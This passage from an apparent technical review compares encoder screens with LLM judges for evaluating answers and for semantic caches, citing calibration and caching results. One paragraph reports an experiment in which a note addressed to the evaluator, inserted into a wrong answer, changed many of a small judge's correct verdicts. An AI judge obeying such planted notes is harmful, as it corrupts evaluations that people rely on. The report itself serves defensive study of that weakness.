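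These savings depend on the first stage having low confidence when it is wrong. The decision models' confidence separated their right verdicts from their wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.90. Cosine similarity provides no comparable measure of confidence, since a high value can mean either a faithful answer or a false one with almost the same wording.

Manipulation can also defeat the first stage. When Subramanian inserted a note addressed to the evaluator into the wrong answer, it changed 23.3% of Jev's correct verdicts and 0.4% of Opus's. If Jev's confidence in a changed verdict were also high, the item would never reach Opus.

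*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) presents a more cautious way to pass items from small judges to larger ones. Each judge decides only if its confidence exceeds a cutoff calibrated on human judgments, and otherwise passes the item on. In a chain of three LLMs, agreement with people stayed close to the chosen target for targets from 70% to 95%. Calibrating an encoder similarly could limit the errors it accepts, but it might then have to pass on almost everything.

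### Screens that make only the safe decision

An encoder can be a safer screen if the decisions it makes alone do little harm. In a semantic cache, rejecting a match only adds time, because the system then computes a new answer. The encoder can therefore reject distant matches by itself and leave the close ones to a stricter check.

*Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes such a cache for business data. After the encoder finds a close match, fixed rules check whether the two questions have the same entities, time period, purpose and direction, such as growth or decline. In a test of 146 questions that looked like a stored question but needed a different answer, all passed the encoder's cutoff and the rules rejected every one.

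The encoder also rejected 7 of 54 true paraphrases, so they never reached the rules. This did little harm, because users still got an answer, though in about 3.4 seconds instead of 0.4. The result may be too favourable, since the test questions contained the kinds of difference that the rules were designed to find. Even so, the encoder was useful for finding candidates, although it had failed completely as a judge.

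An LLM judge cannot catch false matches above the similarity cutoff if it checks only those below it. The cache in *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* immediately reuses an answer, without checking it, if the similarity is high enough. The judge examines matches that fall just short, after the user has been served, so that later requests can reuse the good ones.
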